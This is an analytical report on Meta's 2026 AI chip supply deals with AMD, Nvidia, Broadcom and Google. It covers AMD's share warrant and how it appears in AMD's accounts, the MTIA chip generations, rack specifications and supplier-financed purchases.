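Verano belongs to the same generation as Venice and uses the same Zen 6 core design, according to Wccftech's *AMD EPYC Verano CPUs Will Support LPDDR5X SOCAMM2 Memory*. Many people had expected a new type of core because the name first appeared as AMD's next CPU after Venice. AMD now sells Verano as the EPYC 9006 LP and intends it to host MI500 series GPUs in future racks. This makes it more of a specialised companion to Venice than a replacement, so Meta's agent sandboxes would probably still run on chips like Venice.

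Verano's main new feature is its memory. Компьютерное Обозрение's *AMD показала нове покоління серверних процесорів EPYC «Verano»* (2026) reported that it will be the first EPYC to support LPDDR5X, a low-power type of memory common in phones and thin laptops. A rack full of GPUs already strains the electricity supply and cooling, so saving power on the CPU's memory is useful.

Reports differ on Verano's core count. Scan gave a maximum of 72 cores in July, but *AMD prezentuje procesory EPYC Verano dla AI* (Wedelek, 2026) gave 192 after AMD's presentation at an industry conference in October. The later figure is more likely to be current, though the two could refer to different versions. Lisa Su held up a Verano processor at that conference, so at least a sample exists. AMD plans to launch Verano in 2027, and Scan expected it in the second half of that year.

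Meta is also a lead customer for Verano, and the February agreement provides for versions optimised for its workloads. Meta has more time to influence this chip than it had with Venice, but the design is probably already close to final because the chip is due in 2027.

### Do agents increase the demand for CPUs?

AI agents probably need more CPUs than chatbots do. A chatbot can answer a question with one run of the model, while an agent may load dozens of web pages and run several programs for a single task. Data Center Frontier's *AMD Helios Takes AI Infrastructure Fight to Rack Scale* argues that AI therefore creates more conventional computing instead of replacing it. Muse supports this, because Meta sets aside two CPU cores for each agent in addition to the GPUs that run the model.

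The size of the effect is much less certain, and most of the published numbers come from AMD. AMD forecasts that agents will push the server CPU market above $200 billion a year by 2030 (Fierce Network, *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*, 2026). It puts its current share of that market at 46% (Saleem, *AMD Says It Now Controls Nearly Half Of The Data Center CPU*, 2026). If AMD kept that share, it would sell about $92 billion of server CPUs a year. Its revenue from all products in the September quarter was $13.38 billion, or about $54 billion at an annual rate, so the forecast implies substantial growth.

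The 46% share is not evidence that agents are behind AMD's success. AMD could have gained it by taking customers from Intel in a market that was barely growing. AMD's total revenue isn't conclusive either, because it combines server CPUs with GPUs, PC chips and other products.

Companies' products and purchases are somewhat better evidence. In October, AMD introduced Helion (not to be confused with Helios), a rack of CPUs for agents. AMD probably wouldn't have designed a whole rack for this work unless it expected large orders, though it could be wrong about the demand. Meta plans to use more of Nvidia's Vera CPUs as well as AMD's. But companies often install Vera alongside Nvidia's GPUs, so those purchases may partly reflect demand for GPUs.

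A more direct test would measure how long an agent's tasks spend on each kind of chip. Suppose the hotel booking takes 60 seconds, 20 of them on GPUs. GPUs twice as fast would save only 10 seconds. Faster CPUs might not save much either, because the agent could spend most of the other 40 seconds waiting for the travel website to respond. Neither Meta nor AMD has published this breakdown for Muse.

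## Why did AMD give Meta rights to 160 million AMD shares?

AMD granted the rights in February 2026 to help win Meta's order for up to 6 gigawatts of GPUs. The rights are a warrant, which lets Meta buy new shares from AMD at a fixed price of one cent each. The warrant is in effect a discount on the chips, paid in AMD stock. Meta earns the shares by buying the chips, and by early December it had almost certainly not earned any.

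### What has to happen before Meta gets the shares

AMD issued Meta a warrant for up to 160 million shares on 23 February 2026 and described its terms in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. AMD had about 1.63 billion shares on 30 January, according to its annual report (AMD, 2026), so the warrant equals 9.8% of them. *Meta could end up owning 10% of AMD in new chip deal*, a Financial Times story by Acton (2026), rounded this up. If Meta received all 160 million shares, it would own 8.9% of AMD, because the new shares would also increase the total.

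Meta can obtain a block of shares only after several steps:

1. AMD ships enough GPUs. The first block requires shipment of the first gigawatt, and the last requires Meta to have bought all 6 gigawatts.
2. AMD's stock reaches a target price, which rises from block to block and is $600 for the last. The block then vests, which means that Meta has earned it.
3. Meta meets certain "technical and commercial conditions" of its own. Until then it cannot use even a vested block.
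4. Meta exercises its right to buy, by 5 p.m. New York time on 23 February 2031.

AMD blacked out the detailed schedule in the public copy of the warrant, so outsiders don't know how many blocks there are, how large each is, or what the lower price targets are. The conditions Meta must meet are also secret. They might include getting its software to run well on AMD's racks, which would help AMD sell to other customers, but this is a guess.

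According to the filing, Meta made a binding commitment to buy the first gigawatt, and AMD disclosed no such commitment for the other five. Purchases by another company also count towards the warrant if the chips are only for Meta's benefit. Meta rents a large amount of computing capacity, so a landlord or cloud provider could buy AMD's GPUs on its behalf without reducing the number of shares Meta can receive.

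When the warrant expires, AMD cancels every share that Meta has not earned or cannot yet use. AMD also does this if it ends the purchase agreement early for cause, such as a breach by Meta. Meta automatically receives any shares it was already entitled to buy. To collect all 160 million shares, Meta would have to take a gigawatt of Helios racks about every nine months from October 2026 until the deadline. At 250 kilowatts a rack, that is about 105 racks a week for more than four years.

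### Why a $600 share price was not enough

AMD's stock closed just under $200 the day before the agreement became public, according to Fintool, a financial research service. The $600 target for the last block of shares therefore looked remote. By 7 October 2026 the stock had passed it, and AMD was worth more than $1 trillion. Many investors then wondered whether Meta would receive the 160 million shares, a question that Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares* addressed.

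Meta does not get the shares at that point, because it also has to buy the chips. AMD reported in its quarterly filing that no part of the Meta or OpenAI warrants had vested or become exercisable by 26 September, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). The stock may have crossed $600 only after that date, so the filing alone doesn't show whether any of the warrants vested in October.

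It is very unlikely that Meta had received a full gigawatt of GPUs by early December, regardless of AMD's share price. AMD expected revenue of about $17 billion in the fourth quarter, compared with $13.4 billion in the third. Even if the whole $3.6 billion increase came from GPUs for Meta, it would pay for little more than a third of a gigawatt at the lowest plausible price of $10 billion per gigawatt. AMD had only begun shipping this generation of GPU in the third quarter.

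Colliander (2026) reported in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* that AMD expects to say more in 2027 about when the new shares will start to dilute existing shareholders. This is consistent with the first gigawatt taking until well into that year to ship.

AMD's stock peaked above $600 in October but had fallen below $470 by early November. The effect on Meta's last block of shares depends on terms that AMD has kept secret. If the stock has to reach $600 only once, it may already have met the price condition for that block, years before Meta buys the sixth gigawatt. If it has to be at $600 when the chips ship, or average $600 over several weeks, the October peak may not count.

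### The size of the discount

At $600 a share, the full 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, and Meta would pay $1.6 million for them. It wouldn't even need the cash. The warrant allows Meta to give up a few shares instead of paying, and the number it receives is then

*X = Y × (A − B) ÷ A*

where *Y* is the number of shares it exercises, *A* is AMD's average share price over the previous five trading days, and *B* is the one-cent price. With 160 million shares and a price of $600, Meta would give up about 2,700 shares and receive the other 159,997,333.

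If AMD's share price were $600, the full warrant would be worth 96 times as much as AMD's October purchase of $1 billion of Meta stock. AMD planned to pay the market price for its Meta shares, so it would receive an asset worth roughly what it paid. But it receives almost no money for the warrant and has to earn its return from selling chips.

The warrant is therefore more usefully compared with the value of the chip order. Press estimates of that value start at $60 billion, and the price of a Helios rack implies as much as $132 billion. At $600 a share, the warrant would be worth more than the lowest estimate and about three-quarters of the highest.

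The table shows the discount on one gigawatt, assuming Meta earns the same number of shares, about 26.7 million, for each gigawatt. The actual blocks of shares may differ in size.

| AMD share price | Value of the shares for one gigawatt | Discount if a gigawatt costs $10 billion | Discount if it costs $17 billion | Discount if it costs $21 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200, about the price at signing | $5.3 billion | 53% | 31% | 25% |
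| $450, about the price in late November | $12 billion | 120% | 71% | 57% |
| $600, the target for the last block | $16 billion | 160% | 94% | 76% |

The $10 billion column probably understates AMD's revenue. According to MarketBeat, AMD's chief financial officer, Jean Hu, told analysts on a call in February that she expected "significant double-digit billions" of dollars in revenue per gigawatt, which suggests more than $10 billion. But even at $21 billion, the discount at the November share price would be more than half.

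The late-November price in the table comes from Scott (2026), in the Foreign Policy Journal, who valued each of the two warrants at roughly $72.6 billion. That is the market value of the shares Meta would own if it eventually earned all of them.

### Why the discount grows with AMD's share price

Meta receives a fixed number of shares, so its discount grows only if AMD's share price rises. AMD's existing shareholders gain from the same rise. As the price rose from $200 to $600, their 1.63 billion shares gained about $652 billion in value, far more than the $96 billion the full warrant would be worth at $600.

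The warrant still costs AMD's existing shareholders money. If a $600 share price already reflected all 160 million new shares, the same company would have been worth about $659 a share without the warrant. Shareholders who owned AMD at $200 would then have given up $59 of a possible $459 gain. That is a large payment to one customer, but they would still have gained $400 a share.

Someone who bought AMD stock near its October peak had no such profit. The share price could also rise because of OpenAI's purchases, sales of server CPUs or general enthusiasm for AI, and AMD would then be paying Meta for gains that Meta had little to do with.

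The one-cent price also aligns Meta's interests with those of other shareholders less closely than an ordinary stock option would. An option to buy at $200 is worth nothing if the stock is at $150 when it expires. At $150, Meta's 26.7 million shares for a gigawatt would still be worth $4 billion, provided the stock had met the target for that block. The rising targets partly offset this, since Meta cannot earn the last block unless the stock reaches three times its price at signing, but the target for the first block might be much easier to reach.

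### How the warrant appears in AMD's accounts

US accounting rules treat stock given to a customer much like a price cut. The seller estimates the warrant's value on the day it is granted, then deducts that amount from revenue as it delivers the products. AMD and Meta also agreed in the warrant to treat it as a "sales discount, allowance, or rebate" for tax purposes.

The estimate at the grant date can be far below what the shares are eventually worth. It is based on that day's share price, just under $200 in Meta's case, and allows for the chance that the stock never reaches its targets. Suppose AMD valued the warrant at an average of $100 a share and sold a gigawatt for $20 billion. It would deduct about $2.7 billion and report revenue of $17.3 billion. If the stock stood at $450 when Meta earned its 26.7 million shares, they would be worth $12 billion, but AMD would not deduct the additional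 $9.3 billion from its revenue.

The accounting for that difference depends on the terms of the warrant. If the warrant qualifies as equity, the company keeps the original estimate and never records the later rise as an expense. Otherwise, the company treats the warrant as a liability and revalues it every quarter. Changes in its value then affect profit, but appear on a separate line from revenue.

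AMD appears to be using the second method. Colliander reports that AMD revalues both customers' warrants each quarter, based mainly on AMD's share price. In the third quarter of 2026 it recorded a non-cash charge of $1.097 billion for them, slightly more than it planned to invest in Meta. It had not recorded a similar charge in the previous quarter. AMD recorded the charge before any shares had vested because the accounting follows the deliveries, which had begun.

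The charge came to 66 cents a share. AMD's profit was $1.46 a share under standard accounting rules and $2.09 on its own adjusted measure, which leaves the charge out. An investor who looks only at the adjusted figure misses a cost of winning the two orders. The standard figure can also be misleading, because a jump in AMD's stock lowers its reported quarterly profit even if the chip business is doing well, and a fall should raise it.

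Hu expects the quarterly revaluations to get larger. As AMD delivers more chips, it has to account for more of the shares, so the same change in the stock price will have a bigger effect on profit.

### The same offer to OpenAI

AMD had made an almost identical offer to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, four months before the Meta deal. On 5 October 2025, AMD issued OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million shares at one cent each (AMD, 2025). OpenAI planned to buy up to 6 gigawatts of GPUs, and the first block of shares vests after AMD delivers the first gigawatt. Later blocks depend on further purchases and on AMD's share price. AMD's *Exhibit 4.1*, the text of OpenAI's warrant, has the same formula for exercising without cash as Meta's warrant.

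The chips that count also differ. OpenAI's first gigawatt has to consist of MI450 series GPUs, while Meta's filing refers more loosely to "certain AMD Instinct GPU products", which could include the custom GPU that AMD is making for Meta. The accounting cost is likely to differ too, because AMD's stock price was lower at the time of OpenAI's grant in October 2025 than at the time of Meta's in February 2026, so the same number of shares would normally have been worth less on the day of OpenAI's grant.

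The two warrants together cover 320 million shares. If both customers earned all of them, they would pay $3.2 million in total and own about 16% of AMD after the new shares were issued. At AMD's closing price of about $484 on 3 November, those shares would have been worth roughly $155 billion, according to International Business Times. Each customer has some reason to welcome the other's orders, because they may raise AMD's share price. But each customer's new shares would also dilute the other's stake, reducing Meta's from 8.9% to 8.2%.

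AMD's July 2026 agreement with Anthropic reversed this arrangement. Lilly (2026) reported in *AMD And Anthropic Strike Huge 2-Gigawatt MI450 Chip Deal* that AMD may invest in Anthropic. Such an investment would not dilute AMD's shareholders. The October investment in Meta follows this newer pattern. AMD may have had less need to offer its own stock once OpenAI and Meta had committed to its chips, though it was still putting money into its customers.

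### Did AMD need to pay so much?

In February AMD was trying to sell a rack that no customer had yet run at scale. It had to reserve manufacturing capacity and memory long before it could collect most of the revenue, and OpenAI was its only customer with an announced order of this size. If OpenAI had cut its plans, AMD could have been left with expensive commitments. Meta became a second customer large enough to justify the investment. It also earned far more than OpenAI from its existing business and could pay for its chips out of those earnings.

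A warrant suited AMD better than a cash discount in some ways. AMD kept the cash it needed for expansion, and it owes Meta no shares for any gigawatt that Meta doesn't buy. Meta also has a reason to make the racks succeed, because it gains if AMD's share price rises. AMD said the aim was to "further align strategic interests".

Investors approved of the deal at first. Fortune (2026) reported that AMD's shares rose by more than 9% before the market opened on the day of the announcement. The rise added about $29 billion to AMD's value. Investors had just learned of the 160 million new shares, so they evidently expected the order to bring in more than the warrant would cost.

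Hu predicted that the agreement would increase AMD's adjusted earnings per share. A rough calculation supports this, at least while Meta is buying. With 160 million more shares, AMD would need another $334 million of profit a quarter, or about $1.3 billion a year, to keep adjusted earnings at $2.09 a share. If AMD sold Meta a gigawatt a year for $20 billion, a 7% profit margin after tax would be enough. But the adjusted measure leaves out the revaluation charges, and the new shares would remain after the last delivery, so AMD would then need to earn the $1.3 billion a year from other business.

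A week earlier, Nvidia had won its own large order from Meta without giving it any stock, which is an awkward comparison for AMD. Meta also knew AMD's GPUs well by then, and might have bought many of them without being offered shares, if only to depend less on Nvidia.

Colliander cites a Reuters quote from Bob O'Donnell, an analyst at Technalysis Research, who thinks the incentives played a part in some of the sales but pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia mattered more. If he is right, AMD may have discounted chips it could have sold for more. Nobody outside the negotiations knows how many gigawatts Meta would have ordered without the warrant, or whether it would have committed as early.

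*Story Stocks*, a column on the financial site Briefing.com, raised another objection in February, asking whether Meta had made "take-or-pay" commitments, under which a customer pays even if it doesn't take the goods. According to AMD's filing, Meta has to buy the first gigawatt, but AMD hasn't disclosed what Meta would owe if it didn't. If Meta doesn't buy the other five, AMD can protect itself by withholding the shares. This would limit dilution, but it wouldn't pay for factory capacity that AMD had reserved for those orders.

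AMD also took on a cost with no upper limit. The shares for one gigawatt were worth about $5.3 billion at signing and about $12 billion at the late-November price. If AMD had instead promised Meta a cash discount of $5.3 billion per gigawatt, the amount it owed would not have changed. The warrant would have cost AMD less than that discount if its stock had fallen.

Other chip companies have since offered customers similar terms. Cerebras, which makes very large AI chips, gave OpenAI warrants in return for a $20 billion commitment, and Marvell gave Google the right to buy $12.2 billion of its shares, according to Colliander. As more suppliers do this, large customers become more likely to ask for stock routinely. AMD would find it hard to refuse because it has already granted two of its biggest customers rights to stock equal to almost a fifth of its existing shares.

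## What do Nvidia and Broadcom supply to Meta?

Nvidia sells Meta GPUs, CPUs and network equipment. Broadcom helps Meta develop its MTIA chips and also sells chips for network switches. Before the share sale, Meta had already agreed in February 2026 to buy millions of Nvidia GPUs and committed in April to more than a gigawatt of chips developed with Broadcom. In October Nvidia announced a wider partnership with Meta but gave no quantities. Broadcom does not appear to have announced anything new with Meta that month.

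### The February agreement with Nvidia

The agreement of 17 February covered Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which were already on sale, and their successors, the Rubin GPUs. SiliconANGLE's *Meta agrees to buy millions more AI chips from Nvidia* (2026) reported that Meta would also take about as many Grace CPUs, the predecessors of Nvidia's Vera CPUs, as GPUs. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks need only one CPU for every two GPUs, so if the report is right, Meta must have wanted many of the CPUs for servers without GPUs.

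Neither company published a price or an exact number of GPUs. "Millions" means at least two million, and if those GPUs used as much power as AMD's do in a Helios rack, they would need about 7 gigawatts, more than the 6 gigawatts Meta may buy from AMD. The figure could be much lower, because Blackwell GPUs use less power. Nvidia has also sometimes counted the two pieces of silicon in each GPU package as separate GPUs. If it did so here, the estimate would halve.

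In March, Nvidia (2026) said the seven new chips of its Vera Rubin platform were in full production. At the end of May, Nvidia (2026) described the platform as "ramping into full production", which suggests that output was still growing. Meta therefore probably received few Rubin racks before the summer.

### What Nvidia announced in October

In its October release, Nvidia gave a figure for only one item, its own $3 billion investment in Meta's stock. The supply plans varied in how firm they were:

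| Item | Nvidia's wording | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin systems and Vera CPUs | Meta "intends to expand" its use of them | Intention, no quantity |
| Spectrum-X networking and BlueField-4 chips | Meta "will also deploy" them | Commitment, no quantity |
| Work on the speed and cost of Muse | The companies "intend to further deepen" their work | Intention |
| OpenShell and Sentry software | The companies "will also consider" working together on them | Possibility |

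It is unclear how much of this was new business. Meta might expand its use of Rubin GPUs by ordering more, or by installing the ones it agreed to buy in February. Nvidia (2025) had also announced some of the network equipment a year earlier, when it said that Meta would build switches around Nvidia's Spectrum chips.

The Vera CPUs could take work from AMD, because Nvidia promotes them for AI agents and Meta runs Muse's agents on AMD's EPYC chips. Nvidia sells Vera in CPU-only racks as well as in racks with GPUs. Vera uses the Arm instruction set and EPYC uses x86, so Meta would have to recompile and test its software before moving it. Nvidia's main argument for switching is that Vera does more work per watt.

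Spectrum-X connects the racks. When thousands of GPUs train one model, they finish each step at almost the same time and all send their results at once. Congestion can form and clear before an ordinary network responds, and the whole group may have to wait for the slowest message. Deutscher explains that Spectrum-X checks for congestion at intervals of less than a millionth of a second. It can then route data around the congestion before many GPUs stall.

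Nvidia's BlueField-4 chips take over networking, storage and security work from a server's main CPU, much as AMD's Salina chips do in a Helios rack. Running security software on a separate chip makes it harder for a malicious program on the server to disable that software. Meta's engineers will have to manage two different systems if they use both Nvidia's and AMD's racks.

OpenShell is Nvidia software that runs AI agents in sandboxes, and Sentry monitors what the agents do. Meta already gives each Muse agent its own isolated environment, so it would need to find OpenShell safer or easier to manage than its own system before adopting it. So far, Meta has only agreed to consider OpenShell.

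The joint work on Muse may do more to lower Meta's costs. Engineers can speed up a model on existing hardware, for example by rewriting kernels or handling more users' requests together. If a rack produces twice as many answers, each answer costs about half as much. Meta could hardly reach its goal of a tenfold cut in Muse's computing costs with new chips alone.

Nvidia benefits as well. Some improvements to Muse would help on any chip, but a kernel tuned for a Rubin GPU won't make an AMD GPU faster. The more of this tuning Nvidia and Meta do, the more it would cost Meta to move Muse to other chips.

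### Nvidia's rack and AMD's Helios

The main product of the Vera Rubin platform is the NVL72, a rack with the same number of GPUs as Helios. The compute, memory and connection figures for Nvidia are the ones it published in January 2026:

| Peak specification | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Helios |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 | 72 |
| CPUs | 36 | 18 |
| Compute with 4-bit numbers | 3.6 exaflops | 2.9 exaflops |
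| GPU memory | 20.7 terabytes | 31 terabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | about 1.6 petabytes a second | 1.67 petabytes a second |
| Links within the rack | 260 terabytes a second | 260 terabytes a second |

Nvidia's rack has about 24% more peak compute, and AMD's has about 50% more GPU memory. Their memory bandwidth is almost equal. The extra compute helps most when the rack must process a lot of text at once, such as a long document that a user has just uploaded.

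Nvidia's system reaches 3.6 exaflops for inference, but about 2.5 exaflops for training with 4-bit numbers. It has more CPUs than Helios, but each Vera CPU has 88 cores, while the largest EPYC Venice has 256. With that version of Venice, Helios would have more CPU cores in total.

Nvidia's biggest advantage is experience, which these peak figures don't measure. It had already sold 72-GPU racks to many customers in the Blackwell generation, while Helios is AMD's first rack of this kind. Meta can therefore expect fewer unexpected problems with the NVL72, although a new generation can still have faults.

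### How Meta and Broadcom make a chip

Meta calls MTIA its own chip, but it needs several other companies to make one:

1. Meta sets the architecture. Its engineers study the models they need to run and decide which calculations to speed up, how much memory to include and how the parts should exchange data.
2. Broadcom helps turn this plan into a design that a factory can make. Engineers have to place billions of transistors and the wires between them so that signals arrive on time and no part overheats. Broadcom also contributes circuits it has already developed, especially those that move data on and off the chip.
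3. A foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others, makes the silicon. For MTIA this is TSMC, according to StorageReview.
4. Specialists combine the pieces of silicon with stacks of HBM memory in one package.
5. Meta tests the finished chips, adapts its software and installs them in its data centres.

The two companies have not published exactly how they divide the work. Meta (2026) lists chip design, packaging and networking as Broadcom's areas, so Broadcom may also influence the architecture.

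The connection circuits are a large part of what Broadcom offers. At these speeds an electrical signal distorts within a short distance, and the receiving circuit has to reconstruct it. Broadcom needs such circuits for its network switches anyway, and can spread the cost of developing them over several customers' chips. Broadcom also helped Google develop its TPUs, the custom AI chips it introduced in 2015 (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

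Meta builds each MTIA from chiplets, small pieces of silicon that work together as one chip. The MTIA 300 has one chiplet for computing and two for networking. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) describes the computing chiplet as a grid of small processors, including a few spares so that Meta can still use a chiplet with a minor defect.

The networking chiplets address a problem with GPUs, which often use the same circuits for calculating and for exchanging data with other GPUs. In an August post, Meta (2026) explained that the two jobs then compete, which can leave expensive hardware underused. The MTIA 300 has 12 network connections inside its package, with a combined speed of 1.2 terabytes a second, and separate circuits to manage the data exchange.

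Chiplets also save time, because Meta can replace one and keep the others. Meta aims to release a new chip about every six months, compared with the one to two years it considers normal in the industry. Developing a chip can still take two years from design to production, so Meta and Broadcom have to work on several generations at once. They also have to guess what AI models will need two years ahead, though frequent releases reduce the harm from a wrong guess.

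### The MTIA generations

Meta began with chips that choose posts and ads and is now adding chips that run generative AI models such as Muse. The Spokesman-Review gave the code names of the three newest:

| Chip | Main use | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| MTIA 100 and 200 | Choosing posts and ads for users | In use; Meta had installed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips by March 2026 |
| MTIA 300 | Training the models that choose posts and ads | In use by March 2026 |
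| MTIA 400, or Iris | Generative AI, as well as posts and ads | Lab tests finished by March 2026; production planned for September |
| MTIA 450, or Arke | Generative AI inference | In testing in September 2026; large-scale use planned for early 2027 |
| MTIA 500, or Astrid | Generative AI inference | Large-scale use planned for later in 2027 |

It is uncertain whether Iris met its September date. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September*, repeated a Reuters report that relied on anonymous sources, and Meta declined to comment. News outlets also disagreed about what "production" meant. The News International's *Meta to roll out custom AI chips in September* (2026) took it to mean the start of manufacturing, while Curry (2026), in *Meta’s Custom AI Chip Timeline Just Got More Interesting*, expected chips in Meta's data centres by September. Curry added that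 Iris had reportedly done well in early tests and was ahead of schedule.

In mid-September, The News International's *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (2026) reported that work on Astrid was due to finish in October. The article called Arke a training chip, but Meta designed it mainly for inference.

This focus on inference is the main difference between MTIA and the GPUs Meta buys. Chip companies usually design GPUs for training the largest models, the most demanding job, and customers then use the same chips to answer users. Meta started from the second job, which often depends more on memory speed than on raw compute. heise online's *Meta's AI accelerators to overtake Nvidia & Co. in 2027* gives planned specifications for the two newest chips, which can be compared with AMD's:

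| Peak specification | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 | AMD MI455X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute with 4-bit numbers | 21 petaflops | about 30 petaflops | 40.3 petaflops |
| Memory | 288 gigabytes | 384–512 gigabytes | 432 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 18.4 terabytes a second | 27.6 terabytes a second | 23.3 terabytes a second |
| Power | 1,400 watts | 1,700 watts | up to 2,500 watts |
| Memory bandwidth per kilowatt | 13.1 terabytes a second | 16.2 terabytes a second | 9.3 terabytes a second |

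The MTIA 450 has about half the compute of AMD's GPU, but about 40% more memory bandwidth per watt. The MTIA 500 has about 74% more bandwidth per watt. This could let Meta serve more users from a data centre with the same power supply. The comparison uses planned figures for chips that Meta has not yet deployed at scale, and AMD will have newer GPUs by the time the MTIA 500 arrives.

MTIA racks can also go into buildings that are unsuitable for Helios. Like Nvidia and AMD, Meta connects 72 chips in a rack, but the chips in an MTIA 400 rack draw about 86 kilowatts, less than half as much as the GPUs in a Helios rack. Meta can cool them with liquid that circulates between the rack and neighbouring cabinets, where fans transfer the heat to the air, so an older data centre doesn't need new liquid pipes. The MTIA 450 and 500 use the same racks, so Meta can upgrade the chips without redesigning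 the racks.

Meta says MTIA is much more cost-efficient than general-purpose chips for its own work, but it has published no cost figures. Meta already uses hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, which is reasonable evidence that the claim is true for choosing which posts and ads to show. It is weaker evidence for generative AI, which the earlier chips were not built to run.

### The April agreement with Broadcom

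On 14 April 2026, Meta and Broadcom expanded their partnership to cover several future generations of MTIA. The agreement includes a commitment to more than 1 gigawatt of chips, which Meta called the first phase of a rollout of several gigawatts. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Meta with custom silicon through 2029* put the number of processors in the hundreds of thousands.

The two figures are consistent. If the chips used 72% of the power, as in the earlier estimate for Helios, and the rest went to cooling and other equipment, a gigawatt would run about 514,000 MTIA 450s. Bloomberg's *Meta, Broadcom Deepen Ties on Chips; Tan Departs Meta Board* (2026) described the deal as worth billions of dollars, but neither company gave a price per gigawatt. Unlike AMD, Broadcom did not announce a warrant for Meta.

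The agreement also covers Broadcom's Ethernet technology. Meta designs many of its own network switches and runs them with its own software, the Facebook Open Switching System, but buys the main chip for each switch from a supplier. It has long used Broadcom's chips. Nvidia's Spectrum chips work with the same software, which makes it easier for Meta to make the two suppliers compete for its orders.

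Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, had been on Meta's board since 2024. When the companies announced the agreement, they also said Tan would leave the board when his term ended at Meta's annual meeting. Meta gave the scale of the partnership as the reason. Tom's Hardware interpreted his departure as an attempt to avoid a conflict of interest, since Tan would otherwise have helped oversee a company placing very large orders with his own.

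Tan then began advising Meta on its custom chips, so the conflict of interest partly remains. If he recommends that Meta use more of them, Broadcom would probably sell more. As a director, Tan had a legal duty to act in the interests of Meta and its shareholders, but an adviser's duties are usually narrower and depend on the contract. Meta may accept the conflict because few people know as much as Tan about making custom chips.

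Broadcom had probably been without a seat on Meta's board for several months when it expressed interest in Meta's shares, and its latest known supply agreement with Meta was six months old.

### Did AMD's deal crowd out Broadcom?

In February 2026, the analyst Gil Luria judged that AMD's agreement with Meta had crowded out Broadcom. This was plausible at the time, because Meta had just signed two very large GPU deals within a week, and SiliconANGLE had taken the one with Nvidia as a reason to doubt the future of Meta's own MTIA chips. Meta did not present its plan for four new generations of those chips until 11 March.

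The April agreement makes Luria's judgement look wrong, at least in its strongest form. Meta committed to more than 1 gigawatt of Broadcom-developed chips, and the only binding commitment from Meta that AMD has disclosed is for 1 gigawatt. Meta was growing fast enough to use both companies' chips. According to the July report in The News International, it planned to reach 14 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2027, which Stanciuc described as roughly double its existing capacity.

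Luria could still be right that Broadcom would have won more business without AMD. Meta could run Muse for its users on either AMD's GPUs or the newer MTIA chips, but buying a gigawatt of AMD's GPUs could also earn it AMD shares worth about $12 billion at the late-November price. MTIA chips would have to be far cheaper, or do far more work per watt, to make up for that. Meta's orders beyond the first gigawatt from each supplier will be better evidence of which it prefers.

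### How Meta divides the work

In March, Meta (2026) explained that it uses several kinds of chip because no single one meets all of its needs. The companies' announcements and press reports suggest this division:

| Work | Chips Meta uses or plans to use |
|---|---|
| Choosing posts and ads | MTIA 100 and 200, AMD GPUs |
| Training the models that choose them | MTIA 300, AMD GPUs |
| Training Muse and other large models | Nvidia GPUs, reportedly Google TPUs |
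| Running Muse for users | Nvidia GPUs, probably AMD GPUs, later MTIA 400 to 500 |
| Agents' programs and ordinary web services | AMD EPYC CPUs, Nvidia CPUs |
| Directing data between racks | Broadcom and Nvidia switch chips |

Meta has not published how much of each job goes to each supplier, and their roles probably overlap. Nvidia wrote in October that Muse uses Nvidia infrastructure, and Zuckerberg credited AMD with helping to run Meta's most advanced models. Meta also has a custom-chip partnership with Arm, according to TechSpot.

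Google's role is the least certain. Reuters' *Meta signs multi-billion-dollar deal to rent Google AI chips, The Information reports* (2026) described a multi-year deal, but both companies declined to comment. SiliconANGLE's *Google and Meta reportedly strike new, multibillion-dollar AI chip deal* (2026) added that Meta would use the chips, called TPUs, to train and run its next language models. Renting would give Meta computing capacity in Google's buildings while Meta finishes its own. The News International's *Meta strikes multi-billion-dollar AI chip deal with Google* reported separate talks about buying TPUs for Meta's data centres from 2027, but their outcome is unknown.

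Broadcom may also earn money from the Google deal. TechSpot reports that Broadcom has a long-term agreement to develop and supply future TPUs, so Google may need to buy more from Broadcom if Meta and others rent more TPUs.

Using so many kinds of chip creates extra work for Meta's programmers. In an April post, Meta (2026) explained that a kernel, a small program that runs on a chip, works less well on the next generation of chip than on the one it was tuned for, even within the same family. With four MTIA generations in two years, plus GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, engineers could spend much of their time rewriting the same kernels. Meta has built an AI system called KernelEvolve to automate some of this work. Meta also writes its models in PyTorch, which lets it run the same model on GPUs and MTIA at the same time.

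Meta is in a stronger position to negotiate prices when it can easily move its models to other chips. Nvidia knows that Meta could run some of its work on chips from AMD or Google, or on Meta's own MTIA chips. MTIA can therefore save Meta money even on chips it buys from other companies, though nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much.

Meta's chip suppliers depend on some of the same manufacturers. TSMC makes the main processors for Nvidia, AMD and Google, as well as for Meta's own MTIA chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that these chips need. If TSMC's factories stopped or memory ran short, Meta could not solve the problem by switching chip designers.

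## Are the chipmakers financing their own sales?

The chipmakers are financing their own sales, but only to a small extent in Meta's case. The $5 billion that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom may have spent on Meta's shares is about 3.5% of the capital expenditure Meta has forecast for 2026, and Meta would almost certainly have bought the same chips without that money. The practice is more worrying with customers that have less money of their own, above all OpenAI.

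### What circular financing is

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer that then buys the supplier's products. The funding can be a loan, a guarantee or a purchase of the customer's shares. The financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) pointed out in *Quality of Cash* that ordinary trade credit also fits this description, since a company that ships goods and waits 60 days for payment is funding its customer. So how much the customer depends on the supplier's money matters more than whether the deal is circular.

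The opposite extreme from trade credit is a chipmaker funding a start-up that has no other source of money. Suppose the chipmaker buys $4 billion of the start-up's shares, and the start-up spends all of it on the chipmaker's GPUs. The chipmaker reports $4 billion of revenue. If the chips cost $1 billion to make, it also reports $3 billion of gross profit, a margin close to Nvidia's. But no money has come in from outside. The chipmaker has spent $1 billion making chips and now owns shares in the start-up. If the start-up fails, the chipmaker has lost that $1 billion.

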